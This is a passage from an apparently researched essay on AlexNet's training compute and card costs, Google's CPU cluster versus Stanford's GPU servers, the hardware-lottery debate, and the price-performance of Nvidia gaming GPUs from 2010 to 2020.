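The main uncertainty is the training time. Utilisation would be 34% if the run took five days and 28% if it took six. According to the October 2012 slides, training took "about a week", which would mean 24%. The slides also list 630 million connections, and using that number in place of 715 million multiply-adds lowers the 31% estimate to 27%. A range of about a quarter to a third seems reasonable.

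OpenAI, which Sutskever later co-founded, estimated the total from the hardware instead. It multiplied the cards' peak performance by 5.5 days and an assumed utilisation of 33%, which gave about 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. This is 8% more than the total from counting operations, so 33% seems to have been close to the actual utilisation. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when a paper gives enough detail, since estimates from hardware usually depend on a guess about utilisation.

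*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. At the same utilisation, Krizhevsky's two cards could have done the reduced computation in about three hours.

### What the 3 GB cards cost

AlexNet was trained on the 3 GB version of the GTX 580, which cost more than the standard card. EVGA, a graphics card manufacturer, listed its 3 GB version at $589.99, according to Softpedia's *EVGA Launches 3GB GeForce GTX 580 and Superclocked Model*. Apart from the extra memory, this card was the same as Nvidia's standard design. Accounts of AlexNet often price its cards at $499 or $500 each, which was the launch price of the standard GTX 580.

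Other versions cost more. In January 2011, Widescreen Gaming Forum user Uldred reported in *3GB 580 On the way* that Amazon was taking pre-orders for a card from another manufacturer, Palit, at $628.32. Palit's card had a custom cooler, which may explain part of the price difference.

These prices are 18% and 26% above $499, so a pair of cards cost about $1,180 to $1,260 instead of $998. Hinton may have paid a different amount in Canada. Part of the gap exists because even the standard card started above its $499 launch price, at about $560 on its first morning, only $30 less than EVGA's 3 GB version.

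At $589.99, the 3 GB card delivered 2.68 GFLOP/s per dollar, 15% less than the standard card at its launch price.

Manufacturers had added the extra memory for games rather than neural networks. EVGA was aiming at people who played at high resolution on two or three linked cards, though many of them gained little from it. Fudzilla's *TGT GTX 580 3GB Ultra Charged review* found that a 3 GB card was at most 3% faster than the standard one in *Metro 2033*, but that *Crysis 2* ran much better at its most detailed graphics settings.

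### The cost of one run and of a year of runs

If the two cards cost $1,180 and lasted three years, a 5.5-day run would use 0.5% of their life, or about $6 of the purchase price. At up to 244 watts each, they would use about 64 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $8 at an assumed 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. The run would therefore cost about $14, plus perhaps $2 for the rest of the computer's electricity.

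That figure covers training one network whose design was already settled. The contest entry required at least five such runs, plus the training of two networks on the full ImageNet collection. At the same speed, each pass through that collection's 15 million images would have taken about 18 hours.

The search for a good design took much longer than a single training run. The table compares one run with training the five standard networks in the contest entry, and with a year of continuous training, the most that two cards could have done during the project.

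| | Days on two cards | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of card price | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 5.5 | 4.6 × 10^17 | $6 | $8 |
| Five networks | 27.5 | 2.3 × 10^18 | $30 | $39 |
| A year of continuous training | 365 | 3.1 × 10^19 | $393 | $513 |

A year was enough time for at most 66 full runs. Krizhevsky probably completed fewer, since he could stop unpromising runs early and the cards would sometimes have been idle. He also had to watch the runs so he could manually reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. He divided it by ten each time the network stopped improving.

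Published figures for AlexNet's training compute, including OpenAI's, cover only one run. The whole project may have used dozens of times as much. Even then, a year of continuous training would have cost only about $900 in electricity and wear on the cards.

More than half of that amount is for electricity, which would have cost about $1,540 over three years of continuous use, more than the cards. According to TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, a summary of a conversation between the two researchers, Hinton joked that his group had paid for the cards while Krizhevsky's parents paid for the electricity.

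For a research group deciding whether to try the experiment, the purchase price mattered more than the cost per run. The group had to spend about $1,200 on the cards before it could train one network, but each additional run took five or six days and cost about $8 in electricity.

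## 2012 to 2015: large CPU clusters and small GPU machines

While Krizhevsky was training AlexNet on two gaming cards, a team at Google was training a much larger network on 16,000 CPU cores. In 2013, researchers at Stanford trained a network of similar size to Google's on three servers fitted with gaming cards, for about 1% to 2% of the hardware cost. Over the next few years, most image-recognition research ran on a handful of cards and free software, and needed neither system.

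### Google's thousand machines

The Google team wanted to know whether a network could learn to recognise faces from unlabelled images. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion weights, about 17 times as many as AlexNet, on 10 million frames from different YouTube videos. Its layers learned by reconstructing their own inputs, much as in a deep belief network.

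The network was so large mainly because its neurons, unlike those in AlexNet's convolutional layers, did not share weights. Each neuron took input from only a small patch of the image but had its own weights for that patch.

In FP32, a billion weights take up 4 GB, more than the 3 GB on each of Krizhevsky's cards. Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012), in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, argued that GPUs speed up training only slightly when a network does not fit in the card's memory, which was usually less than 6 GB. Their program, DistBelief, spread the training across ordinary servers instead.

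DistBelief split the network into 169 parts and put each on a machine with 16 cores. Each machine held about six million weights and handled the neurons for one region of the image. It exchanged data with other machines only where a neuron's patch crossed into another region. DistBelief also trained five copies of the network at once, each on a fifth of the images, using 845 machines in total.

Other machines, called parameter servers, stored the current weights and combined what the copies learned. In the simplest version, each copy fetched the weights before every batch of 100 images and sent back its changes afterwards. The copies did not wait for one another, so a broken machine held up only one copy, but they often worked with slightly outdated weights. Dean and colleagues had little theory to justify this, though it worked well in practice. *Google DistBelief paper* (2017), a blog review,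 notes that parameter servers remained in use long after other systems had overtaken DistBelief.

After three days of training on 1,000 machines, the network's best neuron distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy. Answering "not a face" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74%. When the team removed images containing faces from the training set, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%. Other neurons responded to cats and human bodies.

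The team then trained the network on labeled images to sort ImageNet's full collection into about 20,000 categories, which took a week on 2,000 machines. The network chose the right category 15.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier method. On an older version of the collection, with about 10,000 categories, its accuracy was 19.2%. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported 32.6% on that version for a variant of AlexNet, a far smaller network.

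Few other researchers could have repeated Google's experiment. A single run needed 1,000 servers for three days, and the team used another 1,000 to test alternative methods. The software for the experiment, DistBelief, was also internal to Google.

Yet the cluster probably did little arithmetic for its size. Each weight takes part in one multiply-add per image, so a forward pass takes about 2 billion FLOP, 40% more than AlexNet's. Training usually takes three times as much compute as the forward pass alone, so one training pass through the 10 million images takes about 6 × 10^16 FLOP. Even ten passes would have taken only about 30% more compute than AlexNet's training run. Over three days on 16,000 cores, ten passes would average 0.14 GFLOP/s per core, compared with a peak of about 26 GFLOP/s for each core of Intel's Core i7-960.

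Tests by Dean and colleagues also suggest that much of the capacity went to waste. Spreading a network with 1.7 billion weights over 81 machines made training only about 12 times as fast as on one machine. A speech network with 42 million weights ran fastest on eight machines, at 2.2 times the speed of one, and adding more slowed it down. The cluster could train the speech network in less than a tenth of the time a single GPU took, but its fastest configuration ran 200 copies of the network.

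### The same scale on three servers

In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) set out to train networks of this size on hardware that other researchers could buy. Andrew Ng of Stanford worked on both projects, and Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia was also on the 2013 team. Their cluster had 16 servers, each with two quad-core CPUs and four GTX 680 gaming cards with 4 GB of memory apiece. They limited each server to four cards because adding many more would have strained its CPUs, power supply and cooling.

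The main difficulty was the slow connection between the servers. If each card held a complete copy of a network with 250 million weights, the copy would take up 1 GB. A card could calculate the changes to these weights in milliseconds per image. But ordinary Ethernet carried about 1 gigabit per second, so sending 1 GB (8 gigabits) of changes to another server would take at least 8 seconds, and the cards would be idle most of the time.

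The group therefore used InfiniBand, a faster type of network common in supercomputers. It carried up to 56 gigabits per second, enough to send 1 GB in about 0.14 seconds, and delivered small messages within microseconds. The short delay mattered because the group split one neural network across all the cards, which meant no single card had to hold all the weights. Each card handled one region of the image and often needed outputs from cards handling nearby regions before calculating a layer, so the cards had to exchange data frequently.

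The group's first GPU code reached only 300 GFLOP/s per card, because neurons with separate patches and weights cannot be computed as one large matrix multiplication. The group then changed the network so that the neurons in each block shared a patch but kept their own weights. This let the program compute each block as a matrix multiplication, which raised the speed to between 700 and 890 GFLOP/s.

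The table compares the two Stanford networks with Google's. The last three rows give the accuracy of the best neuron for each type of object.

| | Google | Stanford, 3 servers | Stanford, 16 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GTX 680s | 64 GTX 680s |
| Weights | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Training time | 3 days | About 2 days | About 3 days |
| Faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
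| Human bodies | 76.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 74.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The two groups used different training and test images, so small differences between Google's results and Stanford's mean little. Within the Stanford project, cheap cards made a sixfold increase in network size affordable, but the larger network did worse on all three tests. Coates and colleagues, who had kept nearly the same design as the billion-weight network, found this surprising and suggested that networks this large might need new algorithms.

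NVIDIA's *Accelerating AI with GPUs* describes the result as 12 GPUs matching 2,000 CPUs. This is fair as a description of the two training jobs, but it is a poor comparison of the chips because Google's CPUs seem to have used so little of their capacity for arithmetic.

### What the two systems cost

The price of about $20,000 in The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* almost certainly refers to the three-server version of the Stanford system, although the article describes the 16-server cluster. A GTX 680 cost more than $400 at the time, according to SlashGear's *NVIDIA GPU neural network makes Google's cat-spotter look dumb*, so the larger cluster's 64 cards alone would have cost over $25,600. The smaller version's 12 cards would have cost about $4,800, which leaves about $5,000 per server for the other parts.

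In *Accelerating Understanding*, a presentation for Nvidia, Oberlin (2014) gave a price of $33,000 for three servers with 12 GPUs. Assuming the same price per server, this figure and the earlier one imply that the 16-server cluster cost roughly $107,000 to $176,000.

Estimates for Google's system differ even more. The Register put it at about $1 million and Oberlin at $5 million. The lower figure works out to $1,000 per server, which seems too low for a 16-core machine, given that Intel listed a single quad-core CPU at $562 in 2009. But Nvidia had an interest in making the alternative to its cards look expensive. Google's hardware cost 50 times as much as the three-server system by The Register's figures, and about 150 times as much by Nvidia's.

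Oberlin also reported that Google's system drew 600 kilowatts and Stanford's drew 4 kilowatts. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost about $5,200 for three days on Google's system and about $23 for two days on Stanford's.

### ImageNet networks on a few cards

Researchers working on the ImageNet contest mostly trained networks that fitted in one computer. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a modified AlexNet on a single GTX 580 in about 12 days. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) described deeper networks, now called VGG, with up to 19 layers of weights. Each took two to three weeks to train on four GTX Titan Black cards.

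Other groups used similar amounts of hardware. In March 2014, Nvidia demonstrated a New York University network that had trained for two weeks on seven GPUs, according to SlashGear's *NVIDIA Talks Smarter Supercomputers For Better AI*. At the photo-sharing site Flickr, a photo-tagging network took about sixteen days to train on one GTX Titan X or five days on four, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *New Releases of DIGITS, cuDNN to Deliver 2x Faster Neural Network Training* (2015).

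| Network | Cards | Training time | Card-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 2 GTX 580s | 5 to 6 days | 10 to 12 |
| Zeiler and Fergus, 2013 | 1 GTX 580 | 12 days | 12 |
| NYU demonstration, 2014 | 7 GPUs | 14 days | 98 |
| VGG, 2014 | 4 GTX Titan Blacks | 14 to 21 days | 56 to 84 |
| Flickr, 2015 | 1 GTX Titan X | 16 days | 16 |
| Flickr, 2015 | 4 GTX Titan Xs | 5 days | 20 |

VGG took five to eight times as many card-days as AlexNet, even though each card was faster. Researchers were buying more cards and waiting longer because faster cards alone did not supply enough compute. SlashGear put the NYU network's training compute at 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about 54 times AlexNet's. That figure is probably too high, because each card would have had to average almost 3 TFLOP/s, nearly three times what Coates and colleagues measured for matrix multiplication on a GTX 680.

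At Flickr, four cards were 3.2 times as fast as one, but Nvidia's engineers made AlexNet's training only a little more than twice as fast with four newer cards.

NVIDIA's *Accelerate Machine Learning with the cuDNN Deep Neural Network Library* states that no contest team used GPU-trained deep networks before 2012, and that at least 90% of teams used GPUs in 2014.

Some of this growth may reflect free access to hardware. In July 2014, ImageNet announced that Nvidia was providing computing resources to entrants. The following year, Nvidia and IBM offered qualifying teams cloud servers with four GPUs each. Microsoft also used GPUs for the 152-layer network that in 2015 halved the previous year's error rate, according to Nvidia's *GPUs Help Microsoft Build Record-Breaking Image Recognition System* (2015).

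GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 classification contest (Szegedy, 2014, *Building a deeper understanding of images*), was an exception. Google trained the 22-layer network on CPUs with DistBelief. The technical paper on it, *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, estimated that a few high-end GPUs could have trained it within a week. NVIDIA (2015) wrongly presented this as how Google had trained it. A company that already owned enough servers therefore did not need cheap cards, but the estimate suggests that a university laboratory could have used them to train the same network.

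### Free software

Krizhevsky had to write his own GPU code for AlexNet. By late 2014, a student could instead use Caffe, a free program by Yangqing Jia. The user listed a network's layers and training settings in text files, and Caffe ran the training.

In September 2014, Nvidia released cuDNN, a free library of tuned GPU routines for convolution and other common steps in neural networks. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built it into Caffe, so users could use Nvidia's code without learning CUDA.

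The library also made neural network software run faster on existing cards. *cuDNN* (2014), the paper that introduced it, reported that the library sped up Caffe by 36% on a standard network and reduced memory use. According to NVIDIA, Caffe ran 80% faster with the second version than with its original GPU code. At Epoch AI's estimated doubling time of 2.46 years, hardware price-performance would take about two years to improve by 80%.

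Claims about GPU speed-ups over CPUs still called for the caution that Intel's researchers had urged in 2010. Nvidia reported that Caffe with cuDNN trained a network more than ten times as fast on its Tesla K40 server card as on an Intel CPU. InfoQ (2014) reported that Jia thought this figure was probably a little too high, because the CPU routines did not use the processor fully. He still considered GPUs faster and more cost-effective. Rob Fergus of NYU gave a speed-up of 50 times for his group's models, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *How GPUs Help Computers Understand What They’re Seeing*.

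### A student's computer in 2015

The GTX 580 did not support cuDNN, so by 2015 it had become a poor choice for convolutional networks, less than five years after its launch. The usual advice for a student with little money was to buy a second-hand GTX 680 or a GTX 960. A GTX 980 offered better performance, and a second-hand GTX Titan was a cheap way to get more memory. The GTX Titan X suited people with larger budgets.

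The other parts mattered much less than the GPUs, as in Krizhevsky's computer. An expensive CPU was a waste of money, and an ordinary hard disk was fast enough if the images stayed compressed.

Most motherboards held at most four cards, and cards packed side by side in one case heated one another. They slowed down to avoid damage, which could reduce their performance by 10% to 25%. Their standard fan settings suited games better than days of continuous training. Adjusting the fans was easy in Windows but difficult in Linux, which most deep learning software required.

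A four-card computer drew about 1,000 to 1,500 watts, so two weeks of training would use 336 to 504 kilowatt-hours, or about $40 to $60 of electricity at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. For researchers who did not want to build their own, Nvidia introduced the DIGITS DevBox, a deskside machine with four Titan X cards. NeurIPS's *Accelerated Deep Learning on GPUs* describes it as a way to train one network faster or try several designs at once.

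## Whether cheap graphics cards started the deep learning era

By 2015, a student with a gaming card and free software could train the kind of network that had required a specialist programmer in 2012. It is less clear whether cheap cards caused the turn to deep learning. By 2012, ImageNet had also supplied far more labelled images, new training methods had made large networks practical, and Krizhevsky had written unusually fast code. Estimates of training time suggest that hardware explains why nobody trained such a network in the 1990s, but it explains much less of why the breakthrough came in 2012 rather than a year or two earlier.

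### The case for the cards

AlexNet differed mainly in size from the convolutional networks that Yann LeCun built in the 1990s to read handwriting, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Banks used LeCun's networks to read cheques, but neural networks did badly on larger and more complex images, and many researchers gave up on them. No chip of the time could have trained a network as large as AlexNet, so on this view it took about twenty years for processors to become fast enough for the idea to work at that scale.

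People who played video games paid for that processor. *Accelerating epistasis analysis in human genetics with consumer graphics hardware* (2009), which used a GTX 280 to study how genes interact, attributes the speed of the cards to consumer demand for realistic scenes. Nvidia's investors paid for CUDA, which had few users at first. Nvidia's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008, and downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, did not have neural networks in mind for CUDA but hoped scientists would use it for tasks such as weather simulation and oil exploration.

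Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Deep neural networks are a central example. Researchers had worked out the main ideas by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs ran the networks badly, which cost the field decades. Some companies and laboratories built special chips for neural networks in that period, but the chips didn't last because there was no consumer market to pay for further development. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to AlexNet and adds that a good fit with hardware can speed up research by concentrating effort on methods that people can use immediately.

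Cheap hardware also lets researchers try more models. When a vision model fails, its designers often cannot tell whether the idea is wrong or the model was just too small or had bad settings. In *A High-Throughput Screening Approach*, Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues (2009) dealt with this by generating 7,500 three-layer models with random settings. They let each one learn from video clips, then tested how well a simple classifier could use its outputs to tell cars from planes. The best models went on to beat several leading vision systems on other recognition tasks.

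The work took about a week on 23 PlayStation 3 consoles. Pinto and colleagues estimated that a conventional program in MATLAB, a common language for scientific computing, would have needed more than two years at the same cost. Tuned CPU code would have narrowed that gap, as Intel's researchers found it did in other comparisons, but probably not enough to make 7,500 models practical.

### The case for ImageNet

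Fei-Fei Li's earlier dataset, Caltech 101, had about 9,000 images in 101 categories. She noticed that recognition programs improved with more images and greater variety, and decided to build a far larger dataset. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of 140,000 words, and kept about 22,000 countable nouns.

Her group calculated that student assistants would need more than 18 years to choose and label the images, but the work took about two years with Mechanical Turk. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part, and three people checked each of the 14 million images in the final collection.

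Few researchers expected this to be useful. A mentor told Li in 2007 that she had "taken this idea way too far". In 2009 a conference accepted her paper as a poster instead of a talk. Eleven teams entered the first contest in 2010, fewer entered the second, and Li began to wonder whether the dataset was too hard for existing methods.

Without a lot of data, a network as large as AlexNet can overfit, which means it memorises its training images instead of learning features that also work on new ones. Each ImageNet label identifies one of 1,000 categories, or about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million training labels supply about 12 million bits to set 60 million weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that even this was too little to prevent overfitting without special precautions. PASCAL VOC, a widely used benchmark of the time, had roughly 10,000 images in 20 categories, so its labels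 supplied only about 43,000 bits. A network with 60 million weights quickly memorises a set of that size, according to the chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning.

The contests of 2011 are good evidence that the data mattered. The Lugano group already had fast convolutional networks on GTX 580s and was winning contests with small images, but most computer vision researchers kept using other methods. They switched to convolutional networks only after a similar network won on ImageNet by a wide margin.

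But ImageNet was not enough by itself. The best error rate fell by only two percentage points between the first two contests. The winners of both used support vector machines, an older method that draws a boundary between categories based on hand-designed image features.

### The case for algorithms and programming skill

The 2010 winners trained their system for four days on three computers with eight 2 GHz cores each. If every core had done eight operations per clock cycle without pause, the training would have used about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP, or 29% of AlexNet's training compute, though the true figure was surely lower. Still, the older methods already used a fair amount of computing power, which suggests that the choice of method explains part of AlexNet's lead.

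One important choice was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum, x, through a simple function to get its output. Many earlier networks used tanh(x), which flattens out near 1 and −1. When x is far from zero, a small change in the weights barely affects the output, so the network learns slowly. A ReLU outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, so it doesn't flatten out when x is positive.

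In a test on CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25% six times as fast as the same network with tanh. The speedup varies with the network's design, but Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without ReLUs. If the sixfold difference also held for AlexNet, training it once with tanh would have taken about 33 days.

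Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used two main methods to reduce overfitting in AlexNet. The first was to train on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, which multiplied the number of training examples by 2,048, though many were nearly identical. Without this, they would have had to use much smaller networks. The second, dropout, set the output of each neuron in certain layers to zero with a probability of one half each time the network processed a training image, so neurons could not depend on particular other neurons being present. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but the network overfitted substantially without it.

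The table shows how much several other choices reduced AlexNet's error rates, in percentage points, and includes the second graphics card for comparison. Krizhevsky and colleagues gave no top-5 figure for two of these choices.

| Choice | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping all the middle convolutional layers instead of removing one | About 2 | – |
| Second graphics card, with a larger network | 1.7 | 1.2 |
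| Averaging predictions over ten crops of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Reducing a neuron's output when neurons for other filters respond strongly at the same position | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Varying the colours of training images | Over 1 | – |
| Overlapping the regions that the network summarises between layers | 0.4 | 0.3 |

None of these comes close to AlexNet's lead of almost 11 percentage points in top-5 error over the runner-up. Adding them up also wouldn't show how much each cause contributed, because the team measured each one with most of the others in place.

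Programming skill mattered because no library for fast convolution existed yet. Krizhevsky's code ran on two cards at once and reached about 31% of their peak performance. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* reports 30% to 75% for convolutional networks on single GPUs, based on its own much later experiments. It also cites an estimate of 10% for projects that make little effort to optimise. At 10%, one AlexNet run would have taken 17 days instead of 5.5. But Dan Cireşan had also written such code, in Lugano, so the skill was not unique to Krizhevsky.

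### How early the hardware was good enough

If hardware was the main obstacle, older cards should have been far too slow. The time for one AlexNet run on an older processor follows from the training compute of 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP:

days = 4.6 × 10^17 / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 86,400)

The oldest card in the comparison, the GeForce 8800 GTX of 2006, had a peak of 345.6 GFLOP/s, 768 MB of memory and a launch price of $599, according to TechPowerUp's *GeForce 8800 GTX*. The table assumes that every processor runs at 31% utilisation, the same as Krizhevsky's, and at that rate the card would have needed about 50 days. The Core i7-960, which went on sale in late 2009, represents a good CPU of 2010.

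| Hardware | Launched | Price | Memory | Days per run | Runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GeForce 8800 GTX | 2006 | $599 | 0.77 GB | 50 | 7 |
| Two GeForce 8800 GTXs | 2006 | $1,198 | 1.5 GB | 25 | 15 |
| One GTX 280 | 2008 | $649 | 1 GB | 28 | 13 |
| Two GTX 280s | 2008 | $1,298 | 2 GB | 14 | 26 |
| Two GTX 580s (3 GB) | 2010 | $1,180 | 6 GB | 5.5 | 66 |
| One Core i7-960 CPU | 2009 | $562 | Main memory | 168 | 2 |

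The assumption is reasonable for the GTX 280, because Krizhevsky's main convolution reached 39% of that card's peak in 2009. It is less certain for the 8800 GTX, which would have needed over 100 days at 15% of its peak.

The CPU's time depends even more on the code. A run would take 57 days at the 92% of peak speed that Lee and colleagues reached on matrix multiplication. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) typically assumes 17% for CPUs, which gives 306 days. Krizhevsky's CPU code ran at only about 2 GFLOP/s on an older dual-core chip in 2009, and one run at that speed would have taken more than seven years.

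Memory was harder to work around than speed. AlexNet used about 2 GB on each of its two cards, so none of the older cards in the table could have trained it in the same way. But most of that space held results for the 128 images in a batch. The weights, their most recent changes and the next changes needed only about 360 MB per card. If everything else shrank in proportion to the batch, two GTX 280s could have handled about 50 images at a time and two 8800 GTXs about 30. The program could have added up the weight changes from several small batches before applying them, which has the same effect as using one large batch.

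Smaller batches would have kept the cards less busy, though, and the cards would probably have had to exchange data through the computer's main memory. A single 8800 GTX would have had almost no memory left for images. The estimates for older cards are therefore somewhat optimistic.

A researcher with about $1,200 could probably have trained AlexNet on cards from 2006, if the images and methods had existed. By 2010, newer cards at roughly the same price had cut the time per run from 25 days to 5.5. This speedup mattered most in the search for a good design. Krizhevsky could have fitted 66 runs into a year. The same runs would have taken two and a half years on two GTX 280s, four and a half years on two 8800 GTXs, and 30 years on the CPU.

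The contest images became available in 2010. A student who started then with two GTX 280s and needed all 66 runs would have finished no earlier than Krizhevsky did. A laboratory could have saved time by testing several designs at once. Six GTX 280s cost $2,994 at the price Nvidia set in July 2008 and, working in pairs, could have completed 79 runs in a year. Hardware cost alone therefore can't explain why no funded laboratory did this in 2010 or 2011.

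The methods arrived at about the same time as the data. Vinod Nair and Hinton published on ReLUs in 2010, and Hinton's group described dropout only in 2012. ReLUs may have saved as much time as two generations of cards. If they gave the same sixfold speedup as in the CIFAR-10 test, one GTX 280 would have trained a network with ReLUs in 28 days, sooner than two GTX 580s training the same network with tanh. Good code had a similar effect. Two GTX 280s at Krizhevsky's utilisation would have finished before two GTX 580s at 10% utilisation.

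### What a larger budget could have bought

Epoch AI has estimated the largest training run a laboratory could have done on the same cards with an unlimited budget. Its simulator models how quickly GPUs in a cluster can exchange data, and finds the point at which they spend too much of their time waiting for it. For a three-month run on 3 GB GTX 580s, the limit was about 10^26 FLOP, more than 200 million times AlexNet's training compute. Epoch AI describes this as enough to train a model as big as GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The run would have needed 16 million cards, costing about $5 billion in total.

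That price assumes $300 per card, about half what EVGA charged for its 3 GB version. At EVGA's price, the cards would have cost $9.4 billion. It also leaves out everything else:

- **Servers.** The other parts of each four-card server in Stanford's 2013 cluster cost about $5,000. At that rate, 16 million cards would need $20 billion of servers, or $10 billion with eight cards in each.
- **Electricity.** At 244 watts each, the cards would draw 3.9 gigawatts. Three months of that costs about $1 billion at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour.
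- **Network.** Linking millions of servers would cost far more per server than linking three.

A more realistic total, before any extra cost for the network, is $16 billion to $30 billion.

Epoch AI labelled some of the technical inputs as speculative, including the share of peak performance that a card can sustain (85%), the fixed delay for each matrix multiplication, and the delay in sending messages between cards. The result also implies that the cards would average about half their peak performance. At the 31% that Krizhevsky achieved with only two cards, the run would have needed 26 million cards.

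Even if the simulation is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the limit was far above anything researchers tried in 2012. Even a much smaller budget of $1 million would have bought about 540 GTX 580s and the computers to run them, at four cards per server. That is 270 times as many cards as Krizhevsky had, but most of the large training runs from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, according to OpenAI.

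This suggests that willingness to spend limited the scale of training more than chip speed did, but other factors limited it too. OpenAI notes that infrastructure for training on many GPUs was uncommon in those years. There was also too little labelled data to justify a much larger run. AlexNet was already prone to overfitting on 1.2 million images, so a network thousands of times as large would have needed a far bigger dataset or a way to learn from unlabelled data. Better chips did eventually make such runs cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the GPUs used to train GPT-4 cost about $400 million, less than a tenth of its estimate for the GTX 580s.

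Google's work in 2012 suggests that computing power alone was not enough. Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a neural network. If each was as fast as a Core i7-960 core, their combined peak speed was roughly 130 times that of Krizhevsky's two graphics cards, yet Google's network was far less accurate than a variant of AlexNet.

Hooker cites Google's 16,000-core cluster as evidence that CPUs were badly suited to neural networks, and says that four GPUs did the same task a year later, though Stanford's system actually had 12. This is partly right, since the cluster probably did little arithmetic for its size. But Google later trained GoogLeNet, the 2014 contest winner, on CPUs with the same software, so in 2012 it seems to have mainly lacked the right network design.

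### Where the explanations conflict

Hardware, data, algorithms and skill are mostly complements. The large dataset made a large network worth training, while GPUs, ReLUs and fast code made the training short enough to repeat. Li has described AlexNet as the moment when neural networks, big data and GPU computing came together. If the project would have failed had any one of these been missing, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the success each one caused.

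Writers disagree about whether neural networks won on merit or because they suited the available hardware, in which case a different method might have won on different chips. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023), a blog post written partly in reply to Hooker, rejects the hardware explanation and argues that successful methods apply general principles of intelligence to whatever hardware is available. As evidence, it notes that brains and neural networks often represent information in similar ways, although a brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, uses sparse connections and learns from one experience at a time. The author admits to overstating the argument for effect.

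Google's 2014 result is evidence against the strong form of the hardware lottery, because it shows that convolutional networks could beat their rivals without GPUs. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that hardware affected when researchers discovered how good these networks were. Hooker acknowledges that the alternative history is hard to model. Nobody knows how well other methods would have done with chips that suited them and the same amount of effort.

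*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), discussing Hooker's essay, points out that researchers can also influence hardware. Nvidia's tensor cores are an example, but this influence can't explain AlexNet, which ran on gaming cards.

Whether chip prices or willingness to spend mattered more depends on the buyer. To match the speed of two GTX 580s with Core i7-960s, a group would have needed 11 CPUs with code as efficient as Intel's, or 57 at OpenAI's assumed utilisation. The CPUs alone would have cost about $6,000 to $32,000, and the group would also have needed computers to put them in and a way to divide the training between machines. Google could easily have paid for this. For a professor who bought the cards himself and a student who ran them at his parents' house, the difference between that cost and the $1,180 for two cards may well have decided whether the project happened.

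## 2010 to 2020: what each generation of cards cost and delivered

The GTX 580 launched at $499 in November 2010, and the RTX 3070 launched at the same price ten years later. The RTX 3070 had 12.8 times the peak FP32 performance, 5.3 times the memory and 2.3 times the memory bandwidth, and drew slightly less power. Arithmetic performance per dollar therefore grew much faster than memory capacity or bandwidth per dollar. Some of the rise in peak performance came from design changes that helped certain programs a great deal and others hardly at all.

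### Gaming cards

The table gives Nvidia's launch prices, which are not adjusted for inflation and may differ from what shops charged. Peak performance is calculated at the boost clock, the speed a card normally reaches when power and temperature allow. The GTX 580 had no boost clock, so its figure uses its standard clock speed.

| Card | Released | Launch price | FP32 peak (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Power (W) | GFLOP/s per dollar |
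|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 | Nov 2010 | $499 | 1.58 | 1.5 | 192 | 244 | 3.2 |
| GTX 680 | Mar 2012 | $499 | 3.25 | 2 | 192 | 195 | 6.5 |
| GTX Titan | Feb 2013 | $999 | 4.71 | 6 | 288 | 250 | 4.7 |
| GTX 980 | Sep 2014 | $549 | 4.98 | 4 | 224 | 165 | 9.1 |
| GTX 1080 Ti | Mar 2017 | $699 | 11.3 | 11 | 484 | 250 | 16.2 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | Sep 2018 | $999 | 13.4 | 11 | 616 | 250 | 13.5 |
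| RTX 3080 | Sep 2020 | $699 | 29.8 | 10 | 760 | 320 | 42.6 |
| RTX 3090 | Sep 2020 | $1,499 | 35.6 | 24 | 936 | 350 | 23.7 |

The $999 for the RTX 2080 Ti was the starting price for other manufacturers' versions. Nvidia's own version cost $1,199, ran slightly faster, and delivered 11.9 GFLOP/s per dollar.

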